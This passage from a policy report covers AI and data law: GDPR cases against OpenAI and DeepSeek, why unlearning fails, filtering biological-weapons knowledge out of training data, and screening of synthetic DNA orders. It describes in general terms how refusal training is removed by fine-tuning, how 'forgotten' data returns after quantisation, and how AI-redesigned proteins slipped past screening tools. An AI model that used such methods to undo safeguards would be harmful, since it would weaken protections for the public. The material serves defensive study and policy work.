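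Hamburg's argument from fragments would also mean that a compressed file of names contains no personal data, because the names in it aren't legible. The Munich judges who found Grönemeyer's lyrics in OpenAI's weights dismissed a very similar argument. But the regulator is probably right about most people, because little about them can be recovered from the weights, as with obscure novels. The problem with the EDPB's test is that it applies to the whole model, so one memorised address is enough to make a model of several hundred gigabytes personal data.

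The two positions also lead to different treatment of unlawful training. CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024* covers this subject for companies that deploy other people's models. Under the EDPB's approach, if a model is anonymous, its use falls outside the GDPR, however the developer got the data. If it isn't, a company that deploys it should check whether the developer trained it lawfully. Regulators can order a developer to erase the data, retrain the model or, as a last resort, delete it. The FTC's Everalbum order had no exception for anonymous models. A developer that stole its data but trained a model that memorised none of it would lose the model in an FTC settlement of that type, but could keep using it in Europe.

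### Italy against OpenAI and DeepSeek

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and, in some cases, payment details. Ten days later the Garante, Italy's data protection regulator, ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI blocked access from Italy. It got the ban lifted within weeks by publishing a privacy notice, letting people object to the use of their data for training, and adding an age check, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

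In its final decision in November 2024, the Garante found, among other things, that OpenAI had started training its models without first identifying a legal basis, and had failed to report the breach to the Garante. It fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month publicity campaign on Italian television, radio, newspapers and websites. It did not order OpenAI to delete or retrain anything.

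The court in Rome annulled the Garante's whole decision on 18 March 2026 without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, the regulator in the country of a company's main EU office leads cross-border cases. Ireland's regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as that office on 15 February 2024, while the Garante's case was still open. The judge, Damiana Colla, held that the case should have moved to Ireland at that point (Tribunale di Roma (2026)).

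The Garante had tried to avoid this by splitting the case. It sent Ireland the continuing breaches and kept those OpenAI had completed before February 2024. Colla refused to make jurisdiction depend on the type of breach, since a court would then have to examine the merits to determine who could decide them. The Garante also relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion that such changes of office matter "mainly" for continuing breaches. Colla read "mainly" to mean that they can also matter for completed ones.

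Lawyers disagree about what remains of the case. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) expects the Irish regulator to take up the allegations, which the court left intact. *Establish, Then Escape?* doubts that it can, because Ireland had no connection to OpenAI's conduct at the time. In that case no regulator could punish the launch of ChatGPT. The ruling's critics have the stronger argument about incentives, at least, because a company could launch everywhere, wait for investigations and then open an office in the country it prefers. They think the question should go to the EU Court of Justice.

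Until then, Europe's only final decision on ChatGPT's launch is one that a court has annulled. Cross-Border Data Forum also counts results that did not involve fines. In June 2024 the Irish regulator persuaded Meta to suspend training on public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta resumed almost a year later with clearer notices, an easier way to object and filters on outputs. In August 2024 the regulator went to court to stop X from training its Grok chatbot on Europeans' posts, and X agreed to stop. Because Meta publishes its models' weights, a regulator that waited until after the release would have had far less to negotiate over.

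DeepSeek has no office in the EU, so any national regulator can act against it. In January 2025, after its chatbot gained millions of downloads within days, the Garante barred the two companies behind it from processing Italian users' data (Garante, 2026). DeepSeek had told the regulator that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The ban was still in force in March 2026. *Establish, Then Escape?* warns that if DeepSeek opened an office in a friendly member state, the reasoning of the Rome judgment would end the pending cases against it in a dozen countries.

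DeepSeek's model is also open-weight, so Italians can still run it without sending anything to China. That removes one of the Garante's main worries, the transfer of users' conversations, but doesn't help people whose data DeepSeek used in training.

### The false story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen

In 2024 Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The story was invented, but it included his home town and the correct number and sex of his children.

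With noyb's help, Holmen complained to Norway's regulator in March 2025. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, and noyb argued that a small notice about possible mistakes does not excuse a false accusation of murder. It asked the regulator to fine OpenAI and order it to delete the false output and adjust the model. By then ChatGPT had begun to search the web for information about people and no longer produced the story. Noyb said the false association might still be in the weights, and that Holmen had no way to find out. A year later, the annulled Italian decision was still the only one a European regulator had issued against OpenAI, according to Cross-Border Data Forum.

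A rule on training data would not have helped Holmen, because there was probably no document about the invented murders to remove. The model generated a plausible story from his name, a few facts and the pattern of crime reports. He could see the harm in Norway by typing his name into ChatGPT, and the only question was what OpenAI could change.

noyb had earlier filed a complaint in Austria about a wrong date of birth. OpenAI replied that it could block the date from appearing, but only by blocking everything else about the person.

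### Why a model cannot simply forget someone

Training runs in steps. At each step the software takes a small batch of examples, calculates how to nudge every weight so that the model would predict them better, and makes the change:

w(t+1) = w(t) − η · g(t)

Here w(t) is the list of weights at step t, g(t) is the change calculated from that batch, and η sets how far that change moves the weights. Suppose a woman's blog post was in batch 1,000. A developer who had kept g(1,000) could work out the post's share of it and add that back. But the software calculated every later g from weights that the post had already altered, so the post's influence runs through the rest of the training and isn't confined to particular weights.

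The sure way to remove a post from a model is to retrain the model without it. For a leading model this costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and the next request would require it again. Bourtoule and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed splitting the data into shards, training a separate small model on each and combining their answers. To remove a record, the developer retrains only the model trained on it. With 20 shards, one request takes about a twentieth of the computation of full training. The saving shrinks quickly as requests accumulate, because 50 requests spread at random affect on average 1 − (19/20)^50, or about 92%, of the shards. A group of models each trained on a twentieth of the data is also a poor substitute for one large language model, so developers don't build chatbots this way.

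The alternative, approximate unlearning, takes a tiny fraction of the computation that retraining does, but the results are mixed. The usual method reverses the training on the material to be forgotten, adjusting the weights so that the model predicts it worse, while training on other text to protect the model's general ability. In *TOFU*, Maini and colleagues (2024) invented 200 authors, trained models on questions and answers about them, and then tried to make the models forget some of the authors. Because the invented authors appeared in no other training data, the researchers could compare each result with a model never trained on them. None of the standard methods they tried came close to matching that model.

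Other experiments suggest that much of the information is merely hidden. Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that after unlearning designed to keep models useful, the models retained about 21% of what they should have forgotten. When the researchers rounded the weights to four bits each, a routine way to make a model fit on a smaller computer, the figure rose to 83%. The unlearning had changed the weights so slightly that rounding erased many of the changes. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the forgotten facts. The models then recovered 88% of their original accuracy on other forgotten facts that were not in the fine-tuning data.

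In one respect, unlearning is harder in privacy cases than in these tests, because the developer first has to find everything about the person in the training data, including pages that use a nickname or only a job title.

Operators of hosted models mostly use filters instead, which block a name or fact in the input or output without changing the weights. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-response whenever it had to write certain names. These included Brian Hood, an Australian mayor it had falsely described as a convicted criminal, and Guido Scorza, a member of the Garante's board. The filter also blocked answers about everyone else with the same name, so a request from one person with a common name affects thousands of others.

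### The proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The proposal would confirm that developers can rely on their "legitimate interest" to train on personal data without consent, subject to safeguards and a right to object. It would also narrow the definition of personal data, so that information would not count as personal for a company that cannot itself identify anyone from it. A business that downloads a model and has no realistic means of extracting names would then hold no personal data, even if the developer did. This would come close to Hamburg's result on different grounds. In February 2026 the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor urged lawmakers not to adopt the new definition.

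The draft requires developers to remove sensitive information, such as health or religion, that ends up in a model despite their precautions. If removal would take disproportionate effort, they may instead keep the information out of the outputs. Given the limits of current unlearning methods, this exception would probably cover most cases, and European law would accept output filtering as a substitute for erasure. The package was still in the legislative process in June 2026, when ADVANT Nctm advised companies to prepare whatever the outcome.

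### Copies already downloaded

Most of these remedies do nothing about copies that people have already downloaded.

| Remedy | Effect on the developer's model | Effect on downloaded copies |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion of the data | None | None |
| Model deletion order | Destroys it | None, unless the order also binds the holders |
| Retraining without the record | Removes its influence | None; the new version sits beside the old one |
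| Approximate unlearning | Hides or weakens the record | None on old copies; users can partly reverse it in new ones |
| Output filter | Blocks answers, leaves the weights alone | None |
| National ban on the service | Cuts off local users | None |

European law does have some power over the people who downloaded the model. If the weights contain personal data, a company that runs them is responsible under the GDPR in its own right, and Holmen could complain about an Oslo firm whose chatbot told the murder story. The EDPB's advice to check how the developer trained the model also applies to that firm, which usually has little more to go on than the summary that the AI Act requires. Under Hamburg's view, the firm would not have to check the training, but it would still be responsible for what its chatbot said.

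The GDPR does not cover what a person does with data for purely private purposes. Someone who runs a downloaded model at home and asks it about a neighbour is outside the regulation until they publish the answer.

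## Keeping dangerous biology out of training data

A whole subject is as hard to remove from a finished model as one person's details, so some developers worried about biological weapons leave relevant material out of the training data. Large chatbots have learned a good deal of virology, which helps people design vaccines but could also help someone start an epidemic. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it turned on stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with a basic scientific education make biological weapons.

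### Filters, refusals and servers

Developers have three main safeguards. They can filter the training data, so that the model learns little about dangerous biology. They can train the finished model to refuse dangerous requests. If they host the model, they can also run classifiers, smaller programs that scan requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice lists all three as options but requires none in particular.

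Refusal training changes how a model responds but leaves the knowledge in its weights. It is also imprecise. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam, an American open-weight model, refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones.

Classifiers on a server are more flexible because the operator can update them when someone finds a way past them, record attempts, and lift the block for a trusted laboratory. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* acknowledges that a determined attacker may still get round both refusals and classifiers, since neither changes what the model has learned.

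| Safeguard | Where it sits | In a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | The dataset, and through it the weights | Still works; someone would have to add the missing knowledge |
| Refusal training | The weights | Present, but a little fine-tuning removes it |
| Classifiers | The operator's servers | Absent |

Refusals remain in a model when its weights are published, but they only hide knowledge the model still has, and a few hundred steps of fine-tuning are usually enough to expose it. If the model never learned the material, an attacker has to find suitable data and train the model on it. This is why filtering training data gets so much attention from people who want to publish weights safely.

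### The Deep Ignorance experiment

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed public test of this idea. The team, from the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, trained several language models from scratch on the same data, with and without text related to biological threats. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens. These models are small (Beam has 501 billion weights), but few researchers outside the big companies can afford to train even models of this size.

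The filter had two stages. Software first checked each document against a list of about 6,000 specialist terms and flagged those that contained two or more, less than 10% of the total. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, could then identify which of these were really a problem. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a summary for general readers, says that the process covered more than 400 million documents and added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. In the main phase of training, the team skipped the classifier and dropped every flagged document, 8.4% of the total. They tried both approaches in a shorter final phase, where the classifier cleared about half of the flagged documents.

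The team tested the models with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of facts that are fairly harmless in themselves but tend to go with dangerous knowledge. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46%, compared with 25% for guessing, so the team threw out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, but did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

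The team then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the filtered models on 305 million tokens of threat-related scientific text over 10,000 steps. The scores rose but stayed well below those of the unfiltered model. Safeguards added after training had typically failed within a few hundred steps. One of these, circuit breaking, retrains a model to scramble its own processing of hazardous text. It failed quickly even when the team fine-tuned on unrelated encyclopedia articles, as a company might do when adapting a model for its business. The filtered models regained none of the missing knowledge from such articles.

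Filtering did not help when the request contained the information. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract. A model that can search the web may therefore find information that was filtered out of its training data. Circuit breaking reduced the models' ability to use information in the request, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination the team tried withstood every attack.

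An attempt to protect the models further by teaching them false biology failed. The team had another AI system rewrite the hazardous documents with errors, but models trained on the rewritten documents often scored higher on the test than models trained on filtered data alone, possibly because they picked up enough of the field's vocabulary to guess better.

Filtering also seems to work for some kinds of harm but not others. Other researchers found that removing toxic text from training data sometimes made models easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which a model learns from a few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to comply with harmful requests. If they are right, a government could reasonably write a training data rule for knowledge of pathogens but should not expect much from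 a similar rule against abusive chatbots.

The 10,000 steps of fine-tuning used about one token for every 1,800 in the original training, which the paper concedes is not a very large effort in absolute terms. It suggests that the difficulty of getting good data may offer more protection. The WMDP tests and datasets cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble.

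The project's lead researcher, O'Brien (2026), later wrote in an online post that filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models and worried that the paper had painted "a too rosy picture". The paper had played down the problem of users supplying information in their requests, on the grounds that anyone able to look something up hardly needs a model to repeat it. O'Brien now thinks this reasoning suited the chatbots of 2025 but fails for agents that can carry out long technical projects on their own.

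### What developers have found

Anthropic published a similar experiment the same month. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models, one on data that included text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and one on data with that text filtered out. Filtering lowered accuracy on hazardous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing gives 25%, this removed about a third of the model's above-chance accuracy ((33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25)). Scores on ordinary science, prose and code did not drop significantly.

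This effect is much weaker than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, although the two are hard to compare. Anthropic's unfiltered model was less than nine points above chance, and the filter was set to spare ordinary chemistry and biology. Deciding how much to spare is the main difficulty for a company that sells its model to scientists. Anthropic later decided against relying on filtering for chemical and biological weapons. A member of its safeguards staff explained that removing only the most specific material had little effect on what the models could do, and that removing enough to make a difference would also have removed a great deal of useful science. The company prefers classifiers for its hosted models.

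OpenAI cannot rely on safeguards on its own servers for its open-weight models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss*, the documentation for the models it published in August 2025, reports that the company filtered their training data, especially for hazardous biosecurity knowledge, and reused filters it had built for GPT-4o. Before release, OpenAI also simulated an attacker by fine-tuning the larger model to be as dangerous in biology as it could make it, with web browsing included, according to OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025). OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card* reports that the result did not reach the company's "High" level of biological risk, and that existing open models came close to matching it on most tests. These findings support the decision to publish but are little evidence of how well the filter worked, because OpenAI did not compare the model with an unfiltered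 version.

Research in 2026 mostly confirmed that filtering works and clarified how its effect grows with model size. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They kept each document but blocked the model from learning from its medical words and phrases, which preserved more knowledge of neighbouring biology than dropping whole documents did. They also trained models of many sizes, up to 1.8 billion weights. The largest predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. Dropping whole documents instead gave a figure of about one-thirtieth. The filtered models could still learn to refuse medical questions, despite an earlier worry that a model must understand a danger to decline it.

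Filtering requires two training runs if a developer wants to offer some customers a model with virology and others a model without it. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a method from Anthropic and the company AE Studio that needs only one. The developer adds a small removable module to the model for each sensitive subject. When a training batch contains virology, the update changes only the virology module. The developer can later delete the module or leave it in for a trusted laboratory. With four subjects, one training run gives 2^4, or 16, possible versions.

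In tests on models of up to 5 billion weights, deleting a module worked about as well as filtering, and the missing knowledge was about as hard to restore. A developer could in principle publish the weights without the module and host the complete model for approved users. Anthropic has not used the method in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will. It also warns that some dangerous abilities may be too closely tied to general knowledge to separate cleanly.

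### Models trained on genomes and proteins

Chatbots learn biology from text, but other models learn directly from biological sequences and can predict or propose new DNA or proteins, much as a language model continues a sentence. These models are small compared with the leading chatbots, and their developers usually publish the weights because academic laboratories want to run and adapt them. Refusal training works poorly on them because users enter sequences instead of asking questions, and the purpose is rarely clear from the request.

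Their developers have therefore relied mainly on leaving data out. The best-known example is Evo 2, which the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, released in 2025. Its developers trained it on genomes from all domains of life but excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. As they intended, the model did poorly on tasks involving viruses that infect humans. The developers of ESM3, a protein model, left a large set of viral proteins out of its open version, with similar results.

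Filtering biological sequences is simpler than filtering text. Sequence databases label each entry with the organism it comes from, so a developer can exclude a whole category without needing a classifier to judge what a paragraph means. The effect is also fairly selective. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained protein models of five sizes with and without viral proteins. The filtered models made worse predictions about viral proteins, particularly at the larger sizes, and did about as well as the unfiltered models on everything else. The researchers also found that fine-tuning can restore the lost abilities, so they describe filtering as moderately effective but not durable.

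### Biosecurity data levels

If attackers mainly lack suitable data, a government can regulate the data itself instead of each developer's use of it. In 2025, scientists met to mark the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar conference, where biologists had agreed on precautions for genetic engineering. More than 100 researchers then endorsed controls on the most sensitive data. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in Science, followed with a detailed proposal. A companion paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), sorts data into five biosecurity data levels according to how much it would help a model acquire dangerous abilities.

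| Level | Kind of data | Who gets access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | Everyone |
| 1 | General data on viruses that infect animals, plants and fungi | Users under managed access, with logs and download limits |
| 2 | Data on how viruses spread among animals | Users with a verified identity and a hardware key |
| 3 | Data on what makes viruses dangerous to people | Users with approval for the specific project |
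| 4 | Data on variants more dangerous than natural ones | Users who have passed screening in advance |

The proposal would restrict an estimated 1% of biological data, according to *Bioinfohazards*, the Cognitive Revolution's introduction to a podcast interview with Jassi Pannu, one of the proposal's designers. The designers call their sorting of the data preliminary because nobody has systematically tested which kinds contribute most.

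Under the proposal, Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board of experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics to write the classification rules. Scientists would classify their own data before collecting it, ideally with a simple tool from the board. Institutional or regional committees would check these classifications by a fixed deadline, and the board would review the most worrying experiments itself. Scientists could appeal to an independent body. Most American rules on biological research apply only to institutions that accept public money, but these would also bind privately funded laboratories.

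Levels 3 and 4 rely on trusted research environments, where approved scientists send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and staff check the results before anything leaves. England's OpenSAFELY system already works this way for health records. Scientists could also train models in these environments, but no one could take out the weights of a model trained on high-hazard data, so the rule on data would also restrict weights. At lower levels, providers would watch for signs of theft, such as a surge in downloads the week before an employee leaves, and could plant decoy records that no honest project would need.

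*Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) compares the data levels with a proposal from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, to grade access to the biological AI tools themselves. Graded access would work for hosted tools but not for published ones. Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, argues for managed access to data partly on economic grounds, because American biological data is scattered across systems that do not work together. Scientists may accept controls more readily if the controls also bring better organised data.

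### Objections from open science

When biologists share data openly, other laboratories can check their results and often find new uses for the data. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) describes American guidance on federally funded research, which favours open repositories but allows exceptions for privacy, confidentiality and sensitive data. Government policy on AI also pushes towards more sharing. The White House's Genesis Mission aims to train AI systems on massive scientific datasets, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026).

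Bloomfield and colleagues answer that almost everything would stay open, and that scientists already accept similar limits on patients' records. They admit that such limits have worked badly at times. Committees at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to decide on requests for human genetic data, some of their decisions look arbitrary, and appealing is difficult or impossible. The fixed deadlines and the appeals body are meant to prevent these problems, though both would need money and staff.

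An emergency would be the hardest test of data access controls. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) praises the proposal but asks how it would have worked in the first weeks of the pandemic. The proposal lifts restrictions on any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak, so its effect would depend on who decides that an outbreak is significant, and how quickly. Scientists published the new virus's genome around 10 January 2020, and vaccine developers began work within days. The World Health Organization declared an emergency on 30 January. If the exemption had required such a declaration, it would have taken effect almost three weeks after the genome was published.

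Another objection is that the data is already public. Archives hold enormous numbers of viral sequences, and no government can recall every copy. The proposal therefore covers only new data. Its designers expect the most valuable material for an attacker to be laboratory measurements of what particular viruses do, which are expensive to produce and mostly do not exist yet. This expectation is reasonable but could prove wrong. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that some models already make useful predictions from sequences alone, and that the framework would need revision if models can learn enough from sequences.

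If the controls work, they would also make open-weight models safer to publish. A downloaded model that lacks knowledge of dangerous biology is much less worrying if the missing data is kept in a secure environment. Scientists who favour open models could therefore have reason to support limits on a small amount of data.

### Who can check, and who has to comply

Companies say little about their filters. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025) that OpenAI and Anthropic could easily do this kind of filtering, "and who knows if they do it". She attributed the secrecy to competition and fear of copyright claims, the same fear that led Meta to stop naming its training data.

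Outsiders can check a filter's effect more easily than the filter itself, because anyone can put test questions to a model. A low score from a hosted model is weak evidence that filtering worked, because a classifier or refusals may hide what the model knows, as with GPT-4.1's refusal to continue Harry Potter. With open weights, a tester can run the model without a classifier and remove the refusals by fine-tuning to find out what it has learned. Breaches of a filtering rule are therefore easiest to detect in open-weight models, where they matter most, but outsiders can detect them only after release.

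A regulator that wanted to know earlier would have to inspect the dataset. This need not take long, since the filtering run for *Deep Ignorance* took about a day and a half on 80 chips. The inspector would still need some assurance that the developer had trained on the same dataset. Publishing the details for everyone to check would be unsafe, because a list of the removed documents would direct malicious readers to dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code but not the text they had filtered out. The EU's public summary of training data does not fill the gap, because its form asks about measures against illegal content and virology papers are legal.

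Much of the filtering so far is voluntary, and developers choose what to filter. Reflection AI's report on Beam describes filters for personal data and sexual content and leaves filters for specific harms to later work.

Some foreign laboratories have also filtered by choice. In October 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data and from the practice tasks used later in training. On the company's own test, the model scored 81%, against 90.5% for a version without these measures, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026). The filtered model still did better than its predecessor, so filtering slowed the growth of this ability but did not reverse it. This example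 concerns hacking, not biology, but it shows that a Chinese company may see its own reasons to filter. The same month, China proposed export controls on technology for generating malware with AI.

An American rule on training data would not have bound Moonshot, and anyone abroad could download its model once the company published the weights. Controls on access to data reach somewhat further, because a foreign developer would have to apply for restricted American records, but they do not cover data produced elsewhere. The main public sequence archives in the United States, Europe and Japan exchange new entries every day, so a restriction at one would fail unless the others adopted it too. Bloomfield and colleagues say that their framework can work in the long run only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules. They expect countries to agree because none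 gains from the spread of dangerous biological abilities, but negotiations over other weapons have taken decades despite the same common interest. Until countries agree, a government that cannot bind a developer can act at a later stage, for instance by checking orders for synthetic DNA.

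## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A sequence that a biological model proposes cannot infect anyone until somebody makes the molecule, and most scientists order it from a specialist company. A government can therefore apply rules after the output stage, to a supplier that may know nothing about the model. Screening orders works even if the developer never filtered its training data or put a classifier on its servers. This matters because only 3% of biological design tools had any safety measures in 2025, according to Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination*.

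In 2025 researchers made viruses that infect bacteria from genomes designed by the AI model Evo 2, and some of the working ones were different enough from any known virus to count as new species. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a guide published by the Washington think tank IFP, gives this example and compares DNA with more than 200 other possible control points, from pipettes to biosafety cabinets. Staff at Sentinel Bio, which funds screening projects, wrote the guide. Everyone buys the same pipettes, but an order for DNA shows what the buyer wants to make. About 200 companies worldwide sell DNA long enough to form a gene. A third of them are in China, a quarter in the United States and 11% in the EU.

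Price is no longer much of an obstacle to building a virus. The materials for a poliovirus genome cost $300,000 in 2002 and would cost less than $1,000 today. Lack of skill is still an obstacle, at least for beginners. In an eight-week trial with 153 novices, access to chatbots from mid-2025 gave no substantial help with the full set of laboratory tasks needed to build a virus. However, the chatbot group did better on 16 of the 17 individual tasks, and IFP's writers, whose organisation helped pay for the trial, would bet against another null result with newer models.

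### How suppliers check an order

Suppliers check both the sequence and the buyer. Software compares the ordered sequence with databases of "sequences of concern", stretches of genetic code that could help someone build a dangerous pathogen or toxin. Vaccine and diagnostics laboratories need such sequences too, so a match does not mean that the buyer is a criminal.

Suppliers also check their customers. Recent standards largely agree on a tiered system, according to *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis*. Every customer must prove their identity, and anyone who orders a sequence of concern must also show that they are a legitimate user with a legitimate purpose.

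Free software can already compare the sequences, so most of the cost comes from checking customers' publications and employers and searching sanctions lists. IFP cites a study in which a human reviewer cost $14.04 per customer, while an AI-assisted check cost $1.18 and was at least as accurate. A gene-length order typically costs $70 to $210.

Suppliers have had more trouble deciding what belongs on the list, because a broad list delays legitimate research and a narrow one misses threats. By June 2026 no government had published a standard detailed enough to settle the question, though a voluntary consortium had sorted more than 1.1 million sequences by risk.

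### The Microsoft study

Protein design software can propose new versions of a known protein, and screening tools may not recognise them. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports a Microsoft-led test of whether they do. The team used open-source AI software to generate more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern and ran them through four screening tools. The tools did not detect the variants reliably, and thousands got through.

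The team then worked with people across the industry to update the tools. After the update, they caught an average of about 97% of the variants most likely to work. The researchers did not publish the sensitive data. A non-profit, IBBIS, holds it and decides who may see it, much as the proposed biosecurity data levels would work.

The experiment took place entirely on computers, so "most likely to work" is a prediction. According to IFP, similarly redesigned versions of a few harmless proteins did not reliably keep their function when researchers made them. That makes the original gap less alarming than it sounds. IFP also argues that criminals don't need AI as long as some suppliers don't screen orders at all.

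However, the study used design tools from about 2023. In November 2026, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian of Sentinel Bio warned in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that AI agents may make many current screening methods inadequate without further updates. They conceded that screening could become less robust than its supporters once hoped.

### American rules

In 2006 a buyer obtained a fragment of smallpox DNA from a commercial supplier that had not vetted the order properly, according to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*. Leading suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed to screen orders voluntarily. The US health department issued voluntary guidance in 2010 and updated it in 2023, according to *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry*.

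Under the White House's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), scientists with government grants for life sciences research were to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened orders, which gave suppliers a financial reason to screen. A supplier could qualify by stating that it screened, but later tests found that some suppliers who made this statement screened poorly.

On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework. The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* It takes effect in stages until October 2027. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will maintain the list of sequences, verify the screening software and send test orders to suppliers. Suppliers must keep records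 for at least eight years and report suspicious orders. The screening services will also report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI.

| | 2024 framework | November 2026 policy | Senate bill S. 3741 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Buyers with federal research grants | Buyers with federal research grants | Anyone selling synthetic DNA or the machines that make it to people in the US |
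| How a supplier shows that it screens | Its own statement | Software that NIST has verified, plus NIST's tests | Audits and test orders at random intervals |
| Penalty | Tied to funding | Loss of funding, and up to five years without more | Up to $500,000 for a person or $750,000 for an organisation |
| Status | Replaced | In force by stages | Not passed |

Under the new policy, one scientist's violation can count against a whole university, which gives universities a strong reason to police their own orders. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of Science's reporting, says Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would get enough money for the work. The policy makes NIST's duties depend on available funding, and a later president can rewrite it.

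Private purchases are the larger gap. A company with no federal grant can still buy from a supplier that never screens, and a supplier that serves only such companies has little reason to pay for screening. Congress could require all suppliers to screen. The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741), a bill from Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, would give the Commerce Department a year to write binding rules. It would also give established universities a faster procedure and exempt clearly harmless products from customer checks.

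A House bill with a similar aim, H.R. 10197, went to committee on 31 August 2026, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). A narrower bill on technical standards, H.R. 3029, passed the House in July and went to the Senate. Bills that have not become law lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027. NTI wants the sponsors of the two broader bills to merge them and pass the result early in the next Congress.

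A mandate has unusually wide support. In June 2026 researchers and technology executives, including the Nobel laureate David Baker and OpenAI's Sam Altman, asked legislators to make screening compulsory, in an *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping*, which GEN covered. The duty would fall on DNA companies, not model developers, so OpenAI gives up little by supporting it. But major American DNA companies have also endorsed legislation, because they already pay for screening and compete with firms that don't.

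### Britain and the EU

The British government asks suppliers to screen orders in its published guidance but does not require them to. In its 2025 biological security plans, it named mandatory screening as a priority. According to a cost-benefit analysis that IFP cites, a mandate would return £3.50 for every £1 spent, a net gain of £150 million a year over 20 years. Those figures imply a cost of about £60 million a year (150 / 2.5). The estimated benefit depends on the assumed probability of a man-made pandemic, which nobody knows precisely.

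The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act is mostly deregulatory but would legally require screening across the EU. The Parliament and the member states must still approve it. New Zealand has also introduced legislation. In June 2026, IFP reported that no mandate was yet in effect.

### How many suppliers have to screen

The gene synthesis consortium has long estimated that its members hold about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. This figure measures capacity rather than the number of companies, which matters because a criminal needs only one small order, and a small supplier can fill it as well as a large one. IFP wants more than 80% of *companies* to screen orders by 2030.

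A simplified version of IFP's risk model shows why partial coverage helps. Suppose that a screening supplier catches a dangerous order 90% of the time, and that the buyer cannot tell which suppliers screen. If a fraction c of suppliers screen, an order fails with probability s = 0.9c. Suppose that after each failure there is a 50% chance that the police stop the buyer or the buyer gives up, and otherwise the buyer tries another supplier. The chance P of eventual success is then

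P = (1 − s) + s × 0.5 × P, which gives P = (1 − s) / (1 − 0.5s)

| Suppliers that screen | Chance that the buyer eventually succeeds |
|---|---|
| 20% | 90% |
| 50% | 71% |
| 80% | 44% |
| 100% | 18% |

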